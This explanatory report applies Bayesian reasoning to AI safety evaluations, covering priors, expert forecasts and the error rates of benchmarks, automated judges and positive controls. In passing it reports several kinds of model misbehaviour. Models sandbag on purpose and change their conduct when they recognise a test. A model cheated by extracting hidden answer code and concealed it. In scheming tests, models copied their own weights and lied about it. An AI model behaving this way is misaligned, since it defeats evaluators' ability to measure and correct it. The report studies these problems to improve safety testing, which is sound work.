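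Negative results in particular become weaker evidence as they age. At 14 points a year, a model released 18 months ago is about 21 points behind the current frontier, so a paper that found no dangerous capability in it provides little reassurance about a new model. Delays in testing and publishing add to the gap. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, and METR's May 2026 update listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon estimate.

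Published results may also be unrepresentative. For example, 100 studies might test whether models like this one can do some dangerous task, with 30 positive results and 70 negative. If researchers publish every positive result but only one in four negatives, readers see 30 positives and about 18 negatives. They would conclude that 63% of studies find the capability, when the true figure is 30%. Selective publication can also make this figure too low, since a developer may withhold a positive result that would embarrass it or help attackers.

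Results can be missing for reasons other than bias. METR warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models, but it attributes the gaps to limited capacity and says it publishes every estimate it can stand behind once a model is public. It is hard to know from published papers alone which way to correct for missing results, but an assessor who knows why they are missing can judge whether the remaining ones are likely to mislead.

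Evidence from actual use could fill some of these gaps. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office discussed this at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce under the EU code, on 17 July 2026. It covered how information on the real-world use and behaviour of models could support risk assessment and complement the evaluations that companies run before release. This evidence arrives after the release decision for the model in use, but it can inform the prior for the next model. Companies could also pool their forecasts, since each has private results on its own models.

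### Asking experts for probabilities

Expert judgement is useful for questions on which trends and papers provide little evidence, such as where the threshold for a new capability lies. Experts' answers are usable as a prior only if the question states H exactly, including the threshold, the tools available to the model and the effort testers will put into eliciting the capability. Otherwise, two experts may give different numbers because they have different events in mind.

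The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is an elaborate example of structured elicitation. About half of its roughly 170 participants were specialists and half were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recounts that participants debated the questions, the organisers merged groups of superforecasters with groups of specialists for a second debate, and everyone resubmitted individual forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due by 2024 and 2030. For some questions, they also rewarded participants for predicting what their peers would say. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

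Wording can undermine even a careful survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. An early question asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. The answers are not probabilities of the scenarios. If everyone is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", the chance that most of the panel chooses it is close to zero, not 30%. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out.

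The assessor needs to combine the experts' answers into a single figure or a range. Suppose five experts put H at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The median is 30%, the mean is 42%, and averaging the log-odds gives 41%. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, which limits the effect of one careless expert but also discards what a well-informed outlier knows. With disagreement this wide, the reasons behind the 10% and the 90% probably matter more than the choice of formula.

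Experts can also estimate in advance how much a result should change their minds. METR (2025) and the institute tried this with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. On one question, the median probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029 was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When they were asked to suppose that evaluations showed AI systems beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. If each group's medians are treated as one person's answers, they imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.03 for the experts and about 2.5 for the superforecasters.

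Both groups thought they would learn little from a superhuman score on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many members already expected one by 2027. The groups were tiny and members sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the ratios are only suggestive. The method would work equally well for H, and using it before testing would show whether the planned evaluation could change anyone's mind.

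### How well expert panels have forecast AI

Early results from AI forecasting were encouraging. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.146 on AI questions from a tournament that began in December 2018. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25. However, many of the questions had not yet been resolved, and the hard ones may well have been among them.

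Later panels repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants in the 2022 tournament had assigned to results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
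| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The newer panel has made similar errors. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best model of 2026 to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, and did not expect 33% until the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is smaller than it looks because, as a reader commented, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% would have meant about two.

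A forecast from spring 2026 aged almost as quickly. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Both forecasts were still above that measurement, but by less than half an hour, with nearly eight months of the year left.

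Some groups have forecast AI progress better than others. Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, compared several groups' forecasts of benchmark results between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. Here, general forecasting skill seems to be a poor substitute for familiarity with the field.

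The four results in the table are not enough reason to raise every panel's probability. They are not independent mistakes, since one unexpected burst of general progress could have produced them all. Events that a good forecaster rates at 10% should also happen one time in ten, so an assessor who looks only at events that happened can't tell how far to correct. With many resolved questions, the assessor could check how often events rated near 20% occur and correct for the difference. The same forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so it would also be wrong to assume that they are too cautious about technology in general.

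A trend forecast is a useful check on a panel. On the 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat simple extrapolation. Many of those questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, which favours simple rules. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cited a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation. If a panel puts H at 30% and a trend forecast puts it at 73%, the panellists should have a specific reason for the gap, such as a skill that AI systems lack and the index doesn't measure.

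Forecasts of general AI are much less useful as priors, because a model could become dangerous at breaking into networks long before it qualifies as general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to outperform professionals near the top of every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's median expert gives 2050 as the year by which most of the panel will agree that such systems exist, assuming that this happens before 2100, and the median superforecaster gives 2047. Forecasts of harm, such as those in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, have a different problem, because they also depend on who uses a model and which safeguards fail.

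### The objection that priors are arbitrary

All these methods leave room for choice, and the person choosing may have something to gain. A company that wants to release a model benefits from a low prior on danger, but it can also benefit from an impressive forecast, which attracts investors. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that people make some of the grandest claims about AI "with at least one eye on marketing". A critic may say that if anyone can choose the prior, the posterior calculated from it is just an opinion.

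A company that doesn't state a prior still relies on one. If it treats a negative result from an insensitive test as proof of safety, it must already have thought the capability unlikely. Publishing the prior and the reasons for it at least lets others dispute a specific number. If the company publishes the likelihood ratio separately, sceptics can apply it to their own priors.

Reporting a range of priors shows how much the choice of prior matters. In the invented examples, the panel, predecessor and trend gave priors of 30%, 69% and 84%. The table shows how a negative result on each of two invented tests changes these priors. Test A has a sensitivity of 0.40 and test B has a sensitivity of 0.95. Both have a specificity of 0.95.

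| Prior | After a negative on Test A | After a negative on Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 2% |
| 69% | 58% | 10% |
| 84% | 77% | 22% |

People who began far apart agree after Test B that the model probably lacks the capability, but after Test A they still disagree about whether it is more likely than not to have it. The objection is therefore strongest when the test is weak, and running a better test addresses it more effectively than arguing further about the prior.

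Recording the prior before testing prevents a simple form of cheating. A negative on Test A lowers a prior of 84% only to 77%, but a company that wanted to announce a figure below 10% could claim afterwards that its prior had been 14%. Under the EU code, as Zacherl reproduces it, signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before they put the model on the market, and publish a summary where necessary. Either document could include the prior and the date the company set it, although the code doesn't ask for this.

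Assessors can also score past priors, if they find something to score them against. The truth about H may never come out, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking accuracy on intermediate questions that have clear answers. The evaluation result is one such question. A company with a prior of 84% should expect a positive on Test A with probability

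0.84 × 0.40 + 0.16 × 0.05 ≈ 34%

If a company gets positive results much more often than it predicted over many evaluations, its priors are probably too low. But it may instead have underestimated how often its tests flag models, and it needs separate evidence on the tests' error rates to tell which explanation is right.

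## How often AI evaluations miss or wrongly report a property

Developers almost never publish the sensitivity or specificity of a whole evaluation. Researchers have measured error rates for some parts of an evaluation, such as how often an automated scorer misjudges an answer, and have derived others mathematically. To use these partial figures, an assessor needs to know where in an evaluation each kind of error arises.

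### Four ways to miss a property

A test catches a model that has the property only if four steps succeed. The tasks must call for the property, elicitation must bring it out, the testers must run enough trials for it to appear, and the scorer must recognise it when it does. The sensitivity is the product of the four probabilities:

sensitivity = P(covered) × P(elicited | covered) × P(appears | elicited) × P(recognised | appears)

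All four probabilities apply to models for which H is true, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that they are 0.90, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.90. The sensitivity is then their product, 54%, so the test misses nearly half the models it should catch, even though three of the four steps work at least 90% of the time. Running more trials could at most raise the third probability to 1, which would bring the sensitivity to 57%. Better elicitation that raised the second probability from 0.70 to 0.90 would bring it to 69%.

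A scorer that recognises 90% of harmful answers overall might recognise only 60% of long technical ones. If the model's harmful answers are long and technical, the last step should use 60%, which lowers the sensitivity to 36%.

The formula applies to tests in which one recognised case makes the result positive. If the result instead depends on whether a score reaches a threshold, as in the earlier example of network-intrusion tasks, mistakes on individual tasks raise or lower the score and change the result only when the score is near the threshold.

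### Tasks that leave things out and weak elicitation

Coverage is hard to check because testers can't list every situation in which a model might misbehave. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people typed into chatbots. On a measure of shared wording, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble what attackers would type.

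A clean result on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on the rate of harm on another unless the assessor has reason to think the two sets are alike. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. A list of a few hundred prompts can include only a small fraction of such attacks.

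Elicitation can affect test results more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, that models that fail without tools or other support often succeed once testers provide it. It also cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks where models act as agents, differences in elicitation affected performance much more than differences between model versions.

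*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's result as a lower bound on capability and asks developers to publish their elicitation conditions with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies the same reasoning to safety testing in general. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risk.

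Whether a failure caused by weak elicitation is a false negative depends on the wording of H. A model that fails with the developer's own tools may lack the capability if H concerns what it can do with those tools, but the same failure may be a false negative if H concerns what a well-equipped attacker could do with the model. A developer could honestly claim high sensitivity for the narrow version of H and still know little about the broad one.

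A model may also underperform deliberately. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which evaluators tried to identify sandbagging models. The evaluators classified one of five models correctly at first and two of five later, but the researchers say the sample is too small to yield error rates.

### When a model recognises the test

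Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and this can change how they behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several findings about this effect. Abdelnabi and Salem reported in 2025 that artificially changing a model's awareness of being tested shifted its safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. Schoen and colleagues found that adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions.

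Models often behave more safely when they mention being tested. But other research suggests that what a model learned about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely in tests even when it never mentions them. Testers therefore can't rule out this effect by searching a model's reasoning for signs that it noticed the test.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a propensity test, the test's sensitivity falls, because the model has the tendency but doesn't show it. The effect on a capability test is harder to predict, because a model that thinks it is being tested might try harder, or might hold back if it expects a high score to have unwelcome consequences.

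*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) uses a classifier that labels a response as aware of a safety test only if the model explicitly recognises that the user is testing what it will or won't do. The label doesn't apply if the model only refuses a request or thinks about its own guidelines. A tester who counted every cautious answer as awareness would overestimate how often models recognise a test.

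As with sandbagging, extra prompts may add little, because a single decision to behave well can produce a thousand clean answers. Kaur notes that no combination of results can then provide more information than the decision itself.

### Rare behaviour and clean results

A model may do something dangerous only occasionally, even if testers have chosen the right tasks and elicited its usual behaviour. If it does so on a share p of prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance that all n of them give a clean result is

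P(clean result) = (1 − p)^n

If a model shows a property on 1 in 1,000 prompts, a test using the 520 prompts in AdvBench would miss it 59% of the time. The table, from Kaur's July 2026 preprint, gives the chance of a miss for other rates and numbers of prompts.

| True rate of harm | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
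| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Prompts that share a template are not fully independent, so the true chances of a clean result are higher than these.

The table gives miss rates. To update on a clean result, an assessor must also know how often a safer model would produce one. Kaur compares a model that has a harm rate of p with one that has half that rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of

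LR− = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 prompts and p at 1 in 1,000, the more dangerous model gives a clean result 59% of the time and the safer one 77% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, so a clean result lowers a 50% prior that the model is the more dangerous one only to 44%. With p at 1 in 100, the ratio is about 0.07, and a clean result lowers the same prior to 7%. Clean results from benchmarks of this size are therefore strong evidence about common harms but weak evidence about rare ones.

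If a harm is ten times rarer, a tester needs about ten times as many prompts. To cut the odds of the more dangerous hypothesis to a tenth, a tester needs 458 clean prompts if p is 1 in 100, 4,602 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 46,049 if it is 1 in 10,000. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if p is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare, because nobody has reliable rates for the most catastrophic ones.

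Kaur also finds that if the more dangerous model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, a clean result from 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a single failure. Both results favour the safer model, because the more dangerous model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the safer one two or three times. If the more dangerous model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, a single failure favours that model instead, and it carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

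Those comparisons are between two rates of harm. If H is instead the claim that the model can ever produce a certain harmful output, one reproducible example is very strong evidence for H, limited only by the chance that the finding is mistaken. When the output is rare, a test that finds no example is almost no evidence against H.

A test with no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate. After 520 independent prompts without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. After 2,100, the limit is 0.14%. How reassuring that limit is depends on how many people will use the model. A test of 2,100 prompts would almost certainly miss a behaviour that appears once in a million requests, but that behaviour would appear about a thousand times in a billion requests.

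In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate risks over more queries than a test includes. They estimate the probability that each query produces a given behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast behaviours across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The forecast can still fail if real users send kinds of queries that the test left out.

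### Benchmarks that reject correct work

The last of the four steps is scoring. Even automatic tests of code can be wrong about whether a model succeeded. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model must fix a fault in real software, and automatic tests check the fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one problem accepted only solutions with a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description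 hadn't requested.

The auditors looked only at problems that a model tended to fail, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%. If H were the hypothesis that a model could solve at least 90% of such programming problems, a negative result would be likely however capable the model was.

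The audit also found that models had seen test material during training, which is called contamination. For some problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one its reasoning drew on the software's release notes to supply a detail missing from the description. Flawed tests lower the score while contamination raises it, so the total can look plausible even when both errors are large. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also rates the benchmark as flawed.

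OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests again reject correct work, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers chose insufficient checking more often than any other flaw, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents.

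The best model on SWE-bench Pro had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. We can't tell from the score alone how many of those passes were deserved.

### Cheating and three time horizons for one model

It is harder still to score a model that gets the right answer by forbidden means. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model that it had tested with the same software. The 50% time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

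| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

If H is the hypothesis that the horizon is at least 20 hours, the standard method gives a negative result and the other two give positive ones.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can produce a false negative, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success can produce a false positive, because finding a hidden answer takes different skills from writing the software. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

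METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities when it judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones on software and research tasks. Much of that evidence could have informed a prior before the test. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have found a different rate.

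### Automated judges

Many safety evaluations use another language model to judge responses, because people can't read them all. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that these judges tend to flag safe responses as unsafe.

Judges can also err in the other direction, by accepting harmful responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested a judge that passes on uncertain cases instead of deciding them. It confidently accepted 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) but never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two other classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, confidently missed 10.9% and 12.4%. Requiring the judge to be more certain before deciding cut its confident misses to 1.9%.

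These rates concern single responses, and their effect on the whole evaluation depends on how testers combine the verdicts. If testers report the share of harmful responses, the judge's errors distort that share. Let u be the true share. Then

observed share = u × sensitivity + (1 − u) × (1 − specificity)

where the sensitivity and specificity are those of the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If it were looking for harmful responses, a model that never gave one would still get an observed share of 30%. A model with a true share of 10% would get 36%. Rearranging the equation recovers the true share:

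u = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) recommends using a sample labelled by people to estimate how often the judge misses a property and how often it wrongly reports one. According to the paper, running more tasks reduces random variation but leaves the judge's systematic errors in place.

The same paper warns that a judge may be more accurate on one system than on another. In an invented example, two models both give harmful responses 20% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. If its specificity is 0.95 for the first model and 0.85 for the second, the judge flags 22% of the first model's responses and 30% of the second's. The second model looks more dangerous only because the judge wrongly flags more of its harmless responses.

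If a single flagged response makes the whole result positive, a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 1,000 would give a false positive in 41% of runs with 520 independent harmless responses. A judge that misses 11% of harmful responses would hardly ever miss all five harmful responses in a run, unless all five had the same misleading feature.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that false positives also build up in real safety tests. One common attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and picks the response a judge rates most likely to be harmful. With so many attempts, the judge is likely to mistake some harmless responses for harmful ones, so the reported success rate can rise even if the model hasn't become easier to attack.

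### Proxies and artificial scenarios

A test scored without errors can also give a false positive if passing it requires less than H does. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers could count a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code would not run. That is a reasonable test of whether a model is willing to help. But if H is that the model can provide effective help with a cyberattack, counting broken code as a success would overstate the model's capability.

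Contamination creates a similar problem, because a model can recall a memorised answer instead of using the skill the task was meant to require. Multiple-choice questions about a dangerous subject can also be easier than the work they stand in for, since a model may know the facts without being able to carry out that work. Both kinds of positive result are still some evidence of the capability, but the assessor should ask how often a model without it would get the same result.

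Propensity tests often use invented scenarios, because real opportunities for serious misbehaviour are rare and dangerous to create. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) discuss Apollo Research's tests for scheming, which means pursuing a goal by deceiving people. The testers put the goal in the model's instructions and observed what it did. Some models tried to copy their own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and often lied about it afterwards. The testers found evidence of scheming even when they did not strongly push the model to stick to the goal.

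If a model schemes in a test whose instructions set up a conflict, the result is a true positive for the hypothesis that the model sometimes schemes under such instructions. It may be a false positive for the hypothesis that the model often schemes in ordinary use. Ordinary instructions seldom create the same conflict, so the percentage of scheming responses in the test can't be used directly to estimate how often the model schemes in ordinary use. A model might also treat an implausible scenario as fiction and act out the part.

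### Measuring sensitivity with positive controls

Testers can measure an evaluation's sensitivity directly by running it on a positive control, a model already known to have the property, and seeing how often it detects the property. Kaur calls on developers to publish this detection rate with every clean result, along with how often the evaluation flags models that lack the property. According to the preprint, laboratories routinely build suitable models, but almost none report the detection rate.

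In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, a red-team campaign finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as a single trial because testers learn from each response, so their attempts are not independent.

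The false-positive rate is harder to measure, since testers would need models they know to be safe. If they can only establish an upper limit on the rate, Kaur suggests using that limit, which keeps them from overstating what a clean result proves.

Testers also have to decide how dangerous a positive control should be. The model that Bova and colleagues developed shows why this affects the answer. It places danger on a single scale, y, and gives the tests a detection rate, r(y), that can differ from one level to another. If a model's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the probability that the tests fail to show that it has crossed the threshold is

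P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

The further a model is above the threshold, the more chances the tests have to detect it. The illustrations by Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. The published results match detection rates of 2 for a strong set of tests and 0.5 for a weak one. If these rates are the same at every level, even the weak set misses a model at level 10 less than 10% of the time. If both rates fall to 0.1 above level 6 because testing is sparse there, the strong set misses that model about 10% of the time and the weak set about 40%. Moving the threshold well into the sparsely tested range raises the miss rate above 80% for both sets.

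These numbers are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues concluded that real detection rates would be hard to infer from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. They also assumed that tests never give false positives, which is too optimistic given the contaminated and badly scored benchmarks.

### Why error rates may not carry over to a new model

A medical test's error rates depend on the mix of patients, a problem called spectrum bias. If researchers compare severely ill patients with very healthy people, the test will look more accurate than it is among patients with mild or early disease. AI testers run the same risk if their positive controls are much more dangerous than the models they need to assess.

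The weak set of tests, with a constant detection rate of 0.5, would detect 92% of models at level 10 but only 63% of models at level 7. Suppose a developer measures the sensitivity on controls at level 10, but the new model, if it is above the threshold, is at level 7. With a specificity of 0.95 and a prior of 50%, the developer would calculate that a negative result lowers the probability of H to 8%, when the correct figure is 28%.

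A control can also differ from the new model in ways unrelated to danger. Kaur notes that if the new model recognises the evaluation and changes its behaviour, the detection rate measured on the control will overstate the test's sensitivity to the new model. A control trained to show a dangerous tendency may also show it more openly than a model that acquired the tendency by accident.

Automated judges can also misclassify responses. Earlier studies had found high agreement between judges and people, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on responses from four different models under several kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Judges can be less accurate because models phrase their answers differently, attacks can distort the text, and some subjects are harder to judge than others.

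That audit also has a spectrum problem. To save time, the researchers asked people to label only responses that another judge had already flagged. This left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to score, so the judges would probably do better on a full set of responses. The audit also can't measure how often judges miss harmful responses.

Developers can get some evidence about sensitivity without building a control, as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI's monitoring of internal use found relevant incidents. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking.

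However, that evidence comes from a model that misbehaved fairly openly. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional evaluation before release can't rule this out, because checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

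## What to conclude when the error rates are uncertain

An assessor who doesn't know a test's sensitivity, S, can still judge which values are plausible, express that judgement as a probability distribution, and average over it. Beta distributions are convenient because they cover the range from 0 to 1. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a mean of a/(a + b) and becomes narrower as a and b grow. Beta(2, 3), for example, has a mean of 0.40 and puts 90% of its probability between about 0.10 and 0.75. It would suit an assessor who thinks a test probably misses more than it catches but isn't sure. The distributions and priors below are invented unless a source is named.

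### One negative and ten negatives

For a single negative result, only the mean of S matters. If H is true, the probability of a negative is the mean of 1 − S, which is 1 minus the mean of S. With Beta(2, 3) this is 0.60, the same as for a test with a sensitivity of exactly 0.40.

Specificity works the same way, as long as the assessor averages the error rates and not the likelihood ratios. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity that is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.91. The two values of LR+ are 40 and 4.4, which average about 22. But the mean specificity is 0.95, so the correct ratio is 0.40/0.05 = 8. With a prior of 2%, a positive result raises the probability to 14%, not the 31% that the averaged ratio would give.

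Repeated tests are different, because every run has the same unknown sensitivity. If the runs are independent once S is fixed, the probability of n negatives under H is the average of (1 − S)ⁿ. For Beta(2, 3) this works out as

P(n negatives | H) = 12 / [(n + 3)(n + 4)]

Ten negative results therefore have a probability of 0.066. An assessor who fixed S at 0.40 would calculate 0.6¹⁰, or 0.006, and overstate the evidence by a factor of eleven.

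The gap arises because a long run of negatives is also a sign of low sensitivity. If H is true and the test has given ten negatives, the distribution for S becomes Beta(2, 13), with a mean of only 0.13. With perfect specificity, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 for the first negative but 0.87 for the eleventh.

*Checking individuals and sampling populations with imperfect tests* (2020) treats uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity as a systematic error, one that affects every measurement in the same way. More measurements don't reduce it, but it partly cancels in comparisons. If a tester runs the same evaluation on two models, the difference between their rates of harm can be less uncertain than either rate, but only if the test works about equally well on both models.

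### When the method may not work at all

Beta(2, 3) gives almost no weight to sensitivities very close to zero. A tester may have good reason to give them more weight, for instance if the model might recognise every version of the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the method can't detect the property in this model at all, and that S otherwise follows Beta(2, 3). The probability of n negatives under H is then 0.2 plus 0.8 times the earlier figure, so it never falls below 0.2.

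The table shows the probability of H after a run of negatives, for a prior of 90% and perfect specificity.

| Negatives in a row | S fixed at 0.40 | S from Beta(2, 3) | Beta(2, 3), with a 20% chance that the method can't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| 5 | 41% | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 5% | 37% | 69% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 16% | 66% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 1% | 64% |

In the last column, no number of repetitions takes the probability below 64%. If c is the chance that the method can't work, the lowest odds that repetition can reach are

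lowest posterior odds = prior odds × c

With prior odds of 9 and c = 0.2, the lower limit on the posterior odds is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, which is a probability of 64%. If c were 0.05, the limit would fall to 31%. A posterior below 10% would be possible only if c were under 1/81, or about 0.012.

After the first few runs, the assessor would therefore learn more by switching to another method than by repeating the first. If the second method also had an independent 20% chance of being useless, the limit with both would be 26%. But methods often share blind spots, so the real limit would probably be higher.

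### Learning about the test and the model together

A result changes the probability that the test is any good as well as the probability of H. Suppose an assessor has a prior of 90%, the test has perfect specificity, and its sensitivity is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. There are four possible states of the world:

| | Before the test | After one negative |
|---|---|---|
| H true, good test | 45% | 8% |
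| H true, poor test | 45% | 74% |
| H false, good test | 5% | 9% |
| H false, poor test | 5% | 9% |

The negative result lowers the probability of H from 90% to 82% and raises the probability that the test is poor from 50% to 83%. The assessor expected the model to have the property, so the negative result makes the test look unreliable. For someone with a prior of 10% for H, the same result would raise the probability that the test is poor only from 50% to 52%.

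An assessor who is confident in H could use this reasoning to protect that belief from any evidence, by blaming the test each time it comes back negative. A developer who is sure that its model is safe could likewise blame the test for each positive result. Suppose the developer's prior for H is 2%, the test never misses, and its specificity is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.50. A positive result raises the probability of H only to 7%, but raises the probability that the specificity is 0.50 to 94%.

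Both calculations are correct, because both follow from what the assessor believed beforehand. But using the result twice would be a mistake. An assessor who has just concluded that the test is 83% likely to be poor might use that figure to reinterpret the same negative. They would then put H at 87% instead of 82%, and think the test even more likely to be poor. A genuine second negative should lower the probability of H to 79%.

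Writing down the distribution for S before the test prevents this. Someone could still choose a distribution that makes every negative result uninformative, so the distribution also needs support from evidence other than the disputed result.

### Calibrating on positive controls

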